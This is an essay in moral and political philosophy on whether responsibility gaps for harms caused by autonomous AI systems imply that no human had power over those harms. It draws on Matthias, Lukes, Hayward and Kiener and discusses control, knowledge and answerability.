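# Responsibility gaps and human power over autonomous AI systems

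## The responsibility-gap argument and the claim about power

A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm for which it would be unfair to hold any human responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), in discussing machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, and writers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), for example, warns that such an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible.

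According to the responsibility-gap argument, humans cannot fairly answer for what an autonomous system did because they did not control what it did. If no one answers for an outcome, perhaps no one was in charge of it either. An outcome is a power gap if no human, alone or with others, had the ability to bring it about or prevent it. The symmetry claim is that wherever there is a responsibility gap, there is also a power gap.

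The difference between losing responsibility and losing power matters in practice. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways a society spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. These can make up for the lack of anyone to blame, but they don't restore people's ability to stop the accidents.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where responsibility passes with control from the maker to the operator. This happens through the operating manual, which lists what the device will do in normal use. An operator who switches the device on accepts responsibility for what then happens. For simple things, the manual is only a shared understanding. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is fully responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. Sometimes no one is responsible.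 Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio in a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, Matthias thinks we would not hold the technician or anyone else responsible.

Learning machines upset this arrangement, as his elevator example shows. The elevators in an office building use neural networks and reinforcement learning (a method in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results) to keep waiting times short. One of them leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a business meeting, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed the parameters of its own program to suit the building's traffic, so no one at the factory could predict or control what it would do in a given situation. There might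 even be a mathematical proof that the algorithm will eventually reach the minimum overall waiting time, but that would not rule out a long wait for an individual passenger.

The long wait isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because the system learns by trial and error, which inevitably produces some errors. If a conference occupies one floor for a week, a good system will learn to park idle elevators there, and will have to learn to stop doing so when the conference ends.

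In steps, the argument runs:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had suitable control over it. This is the control condition.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict or control its specific behaviour, because the machine changes its own rules in use.
3. The operator cannot do so either, since no manual lists what the machine will do and often no human can supervise it as it runs.
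4. The machine itself is not a candidate for responsibility.
5. So, for some of what learning machines do, it is not just to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias leaves mostly in the background the point that the machine lacks the capacities that would make it a genuine subject of praise, blame or punishment. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) states it explicitly when reconstructing the pessimists' reasoning. Matthias thinks society then has to choose between giving up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, and living with the gap.

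Matthias's conclusion is about responsibility for the elevator's "specific behaviour", in this case the half-hour wait on the 34th floor. In a footnote he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators of this type if the manual did not properly advertise the dangers. He calls that "a different point", and adds that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. His conclusion therefore leaves open who is responsible for the building having a learning elevator at all.

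The loss of control is also easy to overstate. Matthias's conclusion holds only if people have too little control to take on responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes users, developers, deployers and third parties who lack *complete* control over an AI agent. This is a far weaker condition, because nobody has complete control over a dog or a lorry, yet we often blame dog owners and lorry drivers. Matthias's claim of impossibility also varies in strength. In his abstract he writes that prediction is impossible in principle, but by the end of the paper supervision is impossible "either in principle or for economic reasons". One of his examples is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in poor rural areas with no senior pathologist. The obstacle to supervision there is a shortage of pathologists, which people with money can sometimes ease.

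Few of the replies to Matthias accept the argument as it stands. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between fatalists, who think the gap cannot be resolved, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke find many writers between these two positions who try to solve the problem. Some want better engineering, some want a human to accept liability in advance, some spread responsibility over a group, and a few would hold the machine itself responsible.

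### What "responsible" means

People who disagree about responsibility gaps sometimes mean different things by "responsibility". One sense is causal. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has caused it, but it is doubtful that she is to blame for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* observes. Nobody in this debate thinks that humans play no causal role, since humans normally build the systems, as *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, points out.

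Three other senses of responsibility remain. Blameworthiness is deserving blame for a wrong. Answerability is owing others an account of one's conduct, whether or not blame is due. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment. After the episode on the 34th floor, one could ask whether the manufacturer deserves blame, whether the building's owner owes the executive an explanation, and whether either of them must pay for the lost business. Answering "no" to one of these questions does not settle the others.

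Matthias mostly does not distinguish between kinds of responsibility. He describes a responsible person as someone who either should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked (answerability) or is rightly open to reactions such as resentment and censure (blame). He says in a note that he will not usually separate moral from legal responsibility, though he grants that the outcome of the elevator case depends on the country's liability laws.

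Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four senses of the term. They place Matthias's problem in the *culpability gap*, where no one can legitimately be blamed. Their example is a crash involving an automated driving system that no individual could have predicted or prevented. In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain their conduct to each other, as when a doctor relies on an opaque system and cannot give a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* is the same problem between citizens and the state, for instance when an agency bases its decisions on software from a private contractor whose work is hard to scrutinise. The *active responsibility gap* concerns duties before anything has gone wrong. Engineers or managers may not see that preventing harm is their job, or may lack the ability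 or the will to do it.

The two accountability gaps are failures of answerability. Culpability includes blame and, in law, liability. The active responsibility gap does not fit the definition of a responsibility gap at the start of this section, because it can exist without a harmful outcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that learning machines created the culpability gap. They see AI as adding new versions of an old problem, because bureaucracies and corporations were producing harms without culprits long before.

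The responsibility gap has no agreed definition. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) require that the artificial agent did something for which blame is *fitting*, even though no human can be blamed for it. This excludes pure accidents. *Responsibility Gaps* defines the gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept is defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The wide definition counts any harm from an AI system if holding someone responsible would be unfair. It includes accidents, so the symmetry claim has more cases to cover.

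Power gaps are easily confused with what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call *control gaps*. A control gap exists when an agent, often the machine itself, exercises less control than it ought to have or imitate. An elevator that runs without regard for the people it serves could have a control gap in this sense, but there is no power gap if a caretaker standing beside it can switch it off.

### Control and knowledge

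Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. The knowledge condition is that a person is responsible only if she knew, or should have known, what she was bringing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls the two conditions "individually necessary and jointly sufficient".

In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John was free to press the button or leave it alone, but if he mistook it for a light switch, he seems not to be to blame. He might still be to blame if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he did not bother to read a warning sign above the button.

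Philosophers disagree about how much John has to know. The possible requirements are that he be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and his alternatives. On consequences, some require a belief that this kind of harm could follow (that Mary might break her arm), while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. The difference matters a lot for learning machines, because the maker of the elevator may well know that somebody will occasionally wait too long without knowing that this executive will do so on the 34th floor this morning.

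Most philosophers treat control and knowledge as distinct conditions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* names several who make knowledge a component of control. Matthias in effect does the same. On his account, control requires that the agent know the particular facts surrounding his action, be able to form a decision freely, and be able to select from a suitable set of alternatives. That is why he can move so quickly from "the manufacturer could not have predicted it" to "the manufacturer did not control it". Those who treat the conditions as distinct would need a separate argument for that step.

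Control can also be direct, over the act itself, or indirect, through an earlier choice. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention the person who causes a mishap while drunk. He had no direct control by then, but he could have prevented the mishap when he was still sober. With AI systems, the earlier choice is typically to design the system, deploy it or not stop it. When Matthias denies that the manufacturer could control the elevator "in a given situation", he denies direct control.

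Being able to prevent something also differs from being able to bring it about. Jiang and Naumov (2025) illustrate this with the death penalty in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a state board and the governor both support it. Suppose that both refuse, the state executes the prisoner, and a DNA test later shows that he was innocent. Either refusal was enough to guarantee the execution, so the board and the governor each had the ability to bring about the death, but neither could have prevented it alone.

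Jiang and Naumov work with *counterfactual responsibility*, under which a person is responsible for an outcome if she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. By that test, neither the board nor the governor is responsible for the execution. The test can also assign responsibility in startling ways. An uncle of one of the authors braked at a yellow light with a heavy lorry close behind him, and the lorry hit his car. In their model, the lorry driver could not have avoided the collision, but the uncle could have by driving on. The uncle is therefore counterfactually responsible for the crash even though he was trying to obey the law, so this notion does not measure blame.

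They credit the philosopher Harry Frankfurt with the idea that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, though he is famous for attacking it. In his 1969 example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform some action and will interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones wavers. Jones never wavers and acts on his own. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used cases like this to build a theory in which responsibility requires only that a person guide his own behaviour in a way that is responsive to reasons, even if he has no alternatives. Matthias takes his phrase about control "in a suitable sense" from their book but also requires a choice among alternatives, so his control condition is stricter than theirs.

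### The logic of the symmetry claim

Write C for "some human had control over the outcome" and R for "some human is responsible for it". Matthias's control condition is that R requires C:

R → C, or equivalently: not C → not R.

The symmetry claim runs the other way:

not R → not C, or equivalently: C → R.

This is the converse, and a conditional does not imply its converse. A car needs fuel to run, but a car that will not start may have a full tank and a flat battery. Similarly, one can accept everything Matthias says about control and still wonder whether something other than control was missing in a case where no one is responsible. The inference from the responsibility gap to the power gap needs the further premise that control is *enough* for responsibility.

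The usual two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, do not establish that when no one is responsible, no one had power. If the two together are enough for responsibility, then the absence of a responsible person shows only that no one had both. If a caretaker in the 34th-floor example could have switched the elevators to a fixed schedule that morning but had no reason to think that anyone was stuck, no one would blame her for the missed meeting, even though she could have prevented it.

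A defender of the symmetry claim could supply the missing premise in three ways. The first is to treat knowledge as part of control, as Matthias does. The caretaker then had no control, because she did not know that there was anything to do. But "power" then means informed power, and a person can lose it just by failing to notice something. The second is to argue from the facts about AI. If the people around these systems generally do know the risks, ignorance cannot be what excuses them, and a lack of control becomes the likelier explanation. The third is to define responsibility as a kind of power. For Jiang and Naumov, to be responsible for a harm that has happened is to have had a strategy that would have prevented it, so where no one is responsible, it follows by definition that no one had the power to prevent the harm single-handedly. The example of the uncle at the yellow light shows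 the problem with this definition if the claim was meant to be about blame.

The argument's task also depends on which sense of "responsible" is meant. Blame requires a wrong, and people sometimes do harm knowingly, in full control and with good reason. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of a man who breaks a promise to help a friend move house because his mother needs urgent care. He was in control but is not to blame. Control and knowledge together are therefore not enough for blameworthiness, so the symmetry claim needs a strong premise there. It needs a weaker one for answerability, because the man does owe his friend an explanation. For liability, whether control is enough depends on what the law provides.

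Matthias argues that no one had direct control over the machine's specific behaviour. A power gap exists only if no human could have brought about or prevented the outcome, even by an earlier choice or by acting with others. The symmetry claim therefore depends on inferring, from "no one is to blame", something much stronger than the lack of control with which Matthias began.

The possible combinations fit in a small table. Here "responsible" means open to blame, and "control" means direct control at the time.

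| | Someone had direct control | No one had direct control |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone is responsible** | A man burns down his house with a candle, using it in the ordinary way. | A driver who knows that she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. |
| **No one is responsible** | John presses what he reasonably takes for a light switch, and the treadmill throws Mary to the ground. | A technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay. |

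The driver comes from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, which uses her to reject the control condition. The paper argues that knowing the risk and choosing to drive are enough to make her a candidate for punishment. If Matthias's condition concerns direct control, her cell should be empty. If the symmetry claim is true, John's cell should be empty, at least for harms that AI systems cause. The four harms show what each principle rules out, but they refute neither because none of them involves an AI system.

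The examples' positions also depend on how "control" is defined. If indirect control counts, the driver moves to the left, because she could have stayed at home. The Mars vehicle may move too, if somebody could have kept it parked until the storm passed. John moves to the right if control requires knowledge. Matthias would put the elevator at the bottom right, with the Mars vehicle. But if there was a caretaker with a switch, the elevator belongs at the bottom left, with John, unless her ignorance counts as a lack of control.

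## The case that losing responsibility means losing power

The example of the caretaker with the switch shows that the symmetry claim does not follow from Matthias's control condition alone. The claim may still be true, and three decent arguments support it. The first is based on how people show that a responsibility gap exists, the second on what we mean when we call somebody powerful, and the third on what we may ask of a person who knowingly controls an outcome.

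### The argument from lost control

Wherever Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap works, loss of control is one of its premises. So anyone who accepts a gap on these grounds has already accepted that control was missing, and doesn't need to infer it from the gap.

How much control people lose depends on the machine. Matthias traces this loss across several programming techniques, starting with a programmer who writes every line by hand. She can inspect the machine's memory, read the program and change any statement in it. Other people can follow her explanation of how the program works and check it. If the program goes wrong, the error is hers, and she can find and fix it.

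The programmer gives up a little control with expert systems, which derive advice from a store of explicit rules, for example about faults in motors. She no longer decides the order in which the machine applies the rules. Matthias doesn't consider this a big problem, because the programmer can still read and correct each rule.

A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the network gives the desired outputs for a set of examples. The trainer can then try test inputs and watch the results, but she can no longer read what the network has learned or, more importantly in Matthias's view, find out what it hasn't learned.

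Reinforcement learning that continues during operation undermines even these tests, because an elevator that passed them in March may have different weights by June. In genetic programming, the machine also writes its own program. It starts with a population of random candidate programs, discards those that do badly and recombines those that do well until one does the job. A neural network's designer at least chooses its layout and what its inputs and outputs stand for, but a designer using genetic programming loses "even this minimal amount of control".

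Finally, the maker may be unable to watch what the machine does. If it is an autonomous agent, such as a space probe or a program that indexes web pages, she may learn of a fault only much later. She gives up some of her control to the machine and some to its surroundings, especially the many people who use it and whose behaviour it learns from.

These stages do not all fit the AI systems of 2026. The neural network stage does, because the language models that drive today's AI agents are neural networks, although researchers have learned to read some of what happens inside them. Agents that work out of sight are far more common than they were in 2004. An agent may work unobserved for hours on a remote computer, but the people who run it can usually record what it does and stop it, which nobody can do quickly with a vehicle on Mars. The stage of self-written programs fits only in part. Language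 models now write a great deal of software, but mostly as ordinary code that a person can read given enough time.

Learning during operation, on which the elevator example depends, is the part of Matthias's argument that fits language models worst. A developer typically trains a language model, fixes its weights and then releases it. A user's words affect the model's answers, and the system may save notes for later conversations, but the weights stay the same until the developer changes them. Some systems do keep learning after release, such as recommendation systems that adjust to what people click on, and the usual practice could change. Still, the developer of a typical language model cannot say, as the elevator's manufacturer does, that the machine changed its own parameters after it left the factory. The developer can test the same network that people will use, but not on every instruction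 and document it will receive, and much of the unpredictability that Matthias attributed to learning now comes from these untested inputs.

The loss of control is real but partial. A responsibility gap does not follow just because no one had direct control, as the driver with epilepsy shows. To show that no one is to blame, Matthias also has to deal with the people who had indirect control. The best point in favor of the claim that losing responsibility means losing power is that the more thoroughly someone proves that nobody is to blame, the more kinds of control she has to rule out.

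However, people may also escape blame for what a machine does because they have an excuse. Perhaps they could not have known what would happen, or had good reason to take the risk. An excuse removes blame but leaves the person's power as it was. Matthias often relies on excuses himself. He says the programmer of the lung-cancer system cannot justly be blamed, because he did the best he could and society has decided to use a risky technology whose benefits seem to outweigh the risks. People who can decide to use a machine can also decide not to. Matthias objects that we need learning machines for tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis, but we could still give them up, even at the loss of those benefits.

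His argument also covers only a few people, mainly the manufacturer, the programmer and the operator, whereas a power gap has to cover everybody, including the building's owner, the safety inspectors and anyone else who could have kept the elevator out of service. The argument from lost control therefore establishes less than the symmetry claim. It shows only that if no one is to blame for a harm because no one had direct control over it, then direct control was missing. It also works only if "responsible" means blameworthy, because it is much less obvious that someone without control owes no explanation or compensation.

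### The argument from the meaning of power

Some social theorists build responsibility into the idea of power. The sociologist C. Wright Mills contrasted power with fate, by which he meant historical events beyond the control of any group that is small enough to identify, strong enough for its decisions to matter, and able to foresee the consequences "and so to be held accountable". The social theorist Steven Lukes quotes this with approval in *Power* (2021). In his view, to say that someone has power over an outcome is already to hold her at least partly responsible for it. The political scientist William Connolly also builds responsibility into the idea of power, and Lukes refers readers to him for the connection. In *The Terms of Political Discourse*, Connolly wants to give norms of responsibility a larger place in politics.

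If having power over an outcome implies being responsible for it, then where no one is responsible, no one has power. The symmetry claim would then be true because of what "power" means, whatever the facts about AI. Jiang and Naumov get a similar result by defining responsibility as a power to prevent. Lukes instead includes responsibility in the definition of power, which is more interesting because his reasons are independent of the symmetry claim.

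For Lukes, people can be responsible for harm they did not intend, and even for harm that results from their doing nothing. One of his main examples is the political scientist Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, a town built by US Steel. For years there was no public fight over the dirty air, largely because everybody knew how powerful the company was. One activist recalled that when they approached its executives, the executives would nod, agree that pollution was terrible, and do nothing one way or the other. Lukes counts this as an exercise of power, because US Steel could have acted differently and its inaction had consequences.

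Lukes thinks people can exercise power through effects they didn't foresee, but only if they could have foreseen them. Suppose a drug company sells a dangerous drug without knowing that it is dangerous. Lukes thinks the company still exercises power over its customers' lives, because its scientists could have found out. But he asks whether cigarette companies had exercised this kind of power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful, and answers, "Surely not."

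This fits Matthias's argument well. A developer who could have discovered a fault by testing is like the drug company. If no available test would reveal the fault, the developer is like the early cigarette companies, and on Lukes's view would not be exercising power over the people the system harms. If the elevator's manufacturer could not have foreseen the long wait on the 34th floor, Lukes would have to agree that it exercised no power over the executive that morning.

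Lukes uses the term "structure" for cases where people suffer from an arrangement and no one could be responsible. For example, in many large cities, people of modest means cannot find decent housing they can afford. Lukes calls this a structural problem insofar as it results from thousands of renters, buyers, lenders and planners each going about their own business. But he calls identifiable people "powerful because responsible" insofar as they could have made a difference by acting otherwise, such as landlords who discriminate or politicians who ignore problems they could fix.

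Another answer is luck. The political theorist Brian Barry defined a person's luck as the probability that she gets what she wants without trying, and her decisiveness as the increase in that probability if she does try. So:

probability of getting what you want if you try = luck + decisiveness

Suppose the owner of the office building wants short waits for the elevators. She gets them on 95 days out of 100 if she does nothing, and on 97 if she complains to the maintenance firm. Her luck is 0.95 and her decisiveness is 0.02. She nearly always gets what she wants, but hardly ever because of anything she can do. Barry's measure of power also includes how she would fare if other people wanted something different, since power involves being able to overcome opposition, which a lucky person may never meet. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, illustrate the distinction with countries.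 If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful.

Keith Dowding, another political scientist, extended the idea to whole groups. Capitalists, for example, often get the policies they want without doing anything, because politicians who depend on a growing economy provide them anyway. Dowding calls this "systematic luck". He also warns against the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, other people must be stopping them. Likewise, if an AI system's errors happen to favour a company, it doesn't follow that the company could have chosen them. According to Dowding, the way to tell power from luck is to see whether a group can respond when someone challenges its interests.

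Lukes and Haglund object that luck explains very little here. If the same people keep winning, calling them lucky does not explain why. The position of capitalists differs between the United States and Scandinavia because of political choices, and people who look lucky at one moment may owe their position to power that they or others used earlier. People who fail to organise may also look unlucky when someone has made organising risky for them. One of the paper's examples is how President Reagan broke the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s. For AI, the objection means that studies of an accident should also examine earlier decisions, because a harm that seems like bad luck to everyone present may still depend on what someone chose a year before.

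The line between power and luck is also less clear than Barry and Dowding suggest. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he says a word. Since he gets what he wants without trying, he is lucky by Barry's definition. Abizadeh thinks he is powerful, more so than a mafioso who has to plead and bribe. His test for having power in advance is whether the outcome would come about if the person favoured it. The test does not require the person to be responsible for anything, and Abizadeh says explicitly that the concept is not moralised.

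Two of Abizadeh's other examples bear on learning machines. In one, a prime minister has to act in circumstances so uncertain that she can't reliably predict any of the consequences. Abizadeh thinks it would be absurd to conclude that her office gives her no power to bring about effects in the world. If that is right, Matthias can't infer that a manufacturer had no power over an outcome just because it couldn't predict it. In the other, a man takes out his wallet to give alms and a thief robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he didn't exercise power, because he didn't want it to happen. He did, however, have the power beforehand to get himself robbed, and an undercover police officer might have used that same power to catch the thief. The people who make or run an AI system mostly resemble the man with the wallet. They don't want the harm, so they haven't exercised power to bring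 it about. But whether there is a power gap depends on how much power they had beforehand, and they may have had a lot.

### Hayward's objection and Lukes's reply

The political scientist Clarissa Hayward has argued for years that Lukes draws the line between power and structure in the wrong place. In *On power and responsibility*, Hayward (2006) objects that his line excludes a wide range of unequal social constraints from the study of power. Hayward and Lukes then debated the matter in *Nobody to Shoot?*. The title comes from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who has come to flatten his house with a tractor. The driver says that his orders come from the bank, and that the bank's come from the East. When the farmer asks whom he can shoot, the driver replies that maybe there's nobody.

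Hayward starts from Lukes's example of housing. In the twentieth century, industry and middle-class white families left the older American cities around the time large numbers of black Americans were arriving from the rural South. The departures eroded the cities' tax base while demand for affordable housing was rising. No one coordinated this, and most people wouldn't blame a family for moving to a suburb. In Lukes's view, the results are structural and not effects of power.

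But the results were not inevitable either. They depended on where governments and companies invested, on rules that let each municipality control how its land is used and spend its taxes only on its own residents, and on older policies. From the New Deal era to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on close to a third of new American housing, and less than two per cent of those mortgages went to black Americans. Officials were discriminating, and Lukes would readily call that power. By 2008 no government agency discriminated in this way, yet the pattern persisted because white homeowners now had houses, property values and local schools to protect. Hayward thinks it would be strange if the power had vanished when the discriminating officials did. In her view, constraints on people's freedom are relations of power if they are significant, unequal, made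 by people and open to change, whether or not anybody is morally responsible for them.

If this is right, having power over an outcome does not imply being responsible for it, at least where responsibility means blame. This does not by itself refute the symmetry claim, because a power gap is a lack of human power, and zoning rules are not human. Someone could accept everything Hayward says about the power of structures and still hold that no person had any. Her example is awkward for the symmetry claim because people acting together could have changed the rules. Humans therefore had power over the outcome, though perhaps no one was to blame for it.

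Following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, Hayward separates moral responsibility, which is about praise and blame, from political responsibility, which everyone who contributes to an unjust outcome shares. They may not be at fault, but they ought to try to understand how the outcome comes about and act together to change it. So the people in her example can have power without being to blame, but they are still answerable for the outcome.

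Lukes replies that people can criticise and change a structure without calling it powerful, so reserving the word for agents does no harm. He adds that calling structures powerful can do harm, because it helps powerful people to blame the system. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials in Washington said that constraints prevented them from acting. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first responders. Meanwhile, a sheriff in Michigan ignored his governor's plea to wait for formal requests and sent food, water and a rescue team. The constraints were real, but evidently they did not determine what everybody under them would do. Lukes says that an agent has power over something only if she could have acted otherwise, and that people will always dispute whether she could.

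An AI company in Rumsfeld's place might say that competition left it no choice but to release a system early. If that were true, the company would have had no power over the release, and Lukes would look for power elsewhere. But if the company means only that waiting would have been expensive, it had the power and is using the market as an excuse.

In replying to Hayward, Lukes also says that people who did nothing to cause a structural problem but are in a position to help remedy it are "to that extent, responsible and thus powerful". Here "responsible" must mean that others may call them to account for what they do about the problem now, not that they are to blame for it. This makes the link between power and responsibility much more plausible, because anybody who could have made a difference is responsible. The symmetry claim then holds almost automatically, but it no longer applies to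 the gaps that Matthias describes. Matthias argues that no one is to blame for what the elevator did. To get a power gap from Lukes, he would have to show that nobody can even be called to account for having such elevators, and he doesn't try to.

*Power* and the dialogue do not settle where structure ends and agency begins. *Re-structuring Power* criticizes both Lukes and Hayward for not fully showing how power is present in structures and agents at once. This matters less for the symmetry claim than for social theory, since a power gap is about what people could do, however one describes the structures around them.

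### Power as an ability

According to Lukes, the philosopher Peter Morriss thinks we need the word "power" for three purposes. The first is practical. The CIA, for example, wants to know who is powerful in a country so that it knows whom to bribe, and it doesn't care whether they deserve praise or blame. The second is moral, since we also want to know whom to hold responsible. The third is to evaluate a society by asking how far its citizens can meet their own needs and how far they are free from the power of others. If people are powerless because of how their society works, that is a reason to condemn the society, even if nobody intended or foresaw the harm.

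Blame plays a part in only one of these uses, and even there Morriss calls the connection "essentially negative". People can escape responsibility by showing that they lacked power. An alibi works like this, since a woman who was in another city could not have committed the burglary. That is Matthias's control condition, R → C. The symmetry claim needs the converse, which an alibi doesn't support, because someone who could have committed the burglary may not have done it.

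Lukes thinks that Morriss does not go far enough. He argues that countless things influence any outcome, so when we ask who is powerful, we have to choose which of them to look at, and we choose the people we could hold responsible. Social scientists may well choose their subjects this way, but it doesn't follow that the people they pass over had no ability to affect the outcome. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the concept of power*, is harsher, and concludes that Lukes is "not, in fact, using a concept of power at all".

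Lukes has himself moved partly towards Morriss's view. He now says that power is a capacity, which a person may have without ever using, and that his original 1974 account dealt only with its exercise. This changes how his example of the cigarette companies should be read. Before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful, the companies did not exercise power over their customers' lives in Lukes's sense. But they could have stopped selling cigarettes, and some of the people who died would then have lived. So there was no power gap, even if no one was to blame. A developer who innocently releases an AI system with an undetectable fault is in the same situation, because the developer could have chosen not to release it.

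Using responsibility as evidence about power is also circular. To decide whether someone is responsible, Lukes first has to judge whether they could have acted otherwise, which is a judgement about their power. A finding that nobody was responsible for a harm, by Lukes's standards, therefore doesn't help an investigator work out whether anybody could have prevented it, because whoever made the finding must already have answered that question.

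A defender could say that the claim is about informed power, which the cigarette companies lacked. But a power gap would then be much less alarming, because it might close as soon as somebody published a study. Learning about a harm doesn't help if no one was able to prevent it.

### The argument from answerability

This argument has the most modest premise of the three. If a person knows what an AI system is about to do and can stop it, others can at least ask her why she let it go ahead, whether or not she deserves blame. The man who broke his promise to his friend was in this position. Lukes notes that we similarly call officials to account for problems they did not cause, because it is their job to solve them.

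Write C for "this person had control over the outcome", K for "she knew what was at stake" and A for "she is answerable for it". The premise is that, for every person,

C and K → A

So if no one is answerable for an outcome, no one had both control and knowledge. To conclude that no one had control, we must also assume that anyone who had control would have known what was at stake.

Unlike the argument from lost control, this argument isn't circular. It also avoids the usual objection that people sometimes do harm for good reasons. People give those reasons when asked to account for themselves, so having a good reason doesn't stop them from being answerable.

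The caretaker may still be a counterexample, since she had no idea that anyone was stuck. A defender can rule out some cases like hers by also holding people responsible for what they *should* have known. If the caretaker had ignored an alarm, she would have to explain herself despite her ignorance. The only remaining exceptions are people who had control and were blamelessly ignorant, and there may not be many of them once a type of accident has become familiar. By the fifth time an executive has waited half an hour, for example, the caretaker can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

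Knowledge also has to reach someone who can act on it. An engineer may know that a system sometimes gives dangerous advice, while the manager who could withdraw the system has never heard of the problem. If the engineer had no duty to tell the manager, and the manager had no duty to ask, perhaps neither is answerable for the harm. Yet together they could have prevented it, so there is no power gap. In a well-run company, somebody is supposed to make sure that such knowledge reaches the manager, and that person will have to explain why it didn't.

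Another difficulty is how much a person has to know to be responsible. The developer of a language model knows that some users will get bad medical advice, but not which users or when. The developer is perhaps not answerable for each piece of bad advice, but does seem answerable for releasing the system, having known that it would make such errors and been able to hold it back.

This is why the argument, although it's the best of the three, rarely leads to a power gap. It works only when no one owes anybody an account of how the harm came about. Someone may still owe an account when we can't find anyone to blame, or when everyone stays silent. After Katrina, President Bush said in a televised speech that he was responsible "for the problem, and for the solution", but according to Lukes, he never gave an account of what he and his officials had failed to do during the critical days. He still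 owed one. Similarly, if a company refuses to discuss an accident, we can't infer from its refusal whether it could have prevented the accident.

Someone can plainly have control and still seem unable to give an account. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's doctor cannot explain her opaque system's diagnosis, but she knew that the system was opaque and could have decided not to use it. She is still answerable, because answerability is about what she owes the patient, not whether she can explain the outcome, so she is not a counterexample to the premise. She can tell the patient why she trusted the system, and the patient is entitled to ask.

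## Views on which someone answers without having been in control

The doctor with the opaque system is answerable because she chose to use it. Some philosophers require much less than such a choice. They drop the control condition, so a person may have to answer for a harm she could not control. Others keep the condition but look for control earlier, typically in somebody's decision about how to build or use the machine, and they think there is nearly always such a decision. Both groups deny that lost control leaves a responsibility gap. On either view, someone is responsible far more often than Matthias thought. This affects the symmetry claim, which applies only when nobody is responsible.

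### Strict moral answerability

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), drops the control condition. His topic is answerability, not blame. For him, answering means justifying what one did by explaining what good one saw in it. An eyewitness can report what happened but has nothing to justify. In Kiener's view, two things are enough to make a person answerable for a harm:

1. She caused it or contributed to causing it.
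2. She already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither clause mentions control, knowledge or fault, which is why he calls this *strict* moral answerability. The word comes from law, where strict liability can make even a careful person pay or face punishment. A strictly answerable person only has to give an answer, and "I was careful" is an acceptable one.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child, though he was not negligent and could not have foreseen the accident. Williams was interested in the special kind of regret the driver feels at having been the one who did it, while Kiener asks what the driver owes. The driver still caused the accident, and everyone who drives has an obligation to prevent accidents, so he is answerable to the child's parents. They may ask him how it happened and whether he took care.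 He owes them a reply even if they already know that he did nothing wrong, because they may need to hear it from him. He might say only that he tried his hardest to drive safely and could not have stopped what happened. This is a decent answer, and in giving it he denies that he had control, so the fact that he is answerable can't be evidence that he controlled the collision.

Most philosophers who write about answerability would disagree with Kiener about the driver. David Shoemaker, for instance, thinks that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The driver sees no reason to hit children and has no grounds for driving differently in future, so Shoemaker concludes that the driver is not answerable for the accident.

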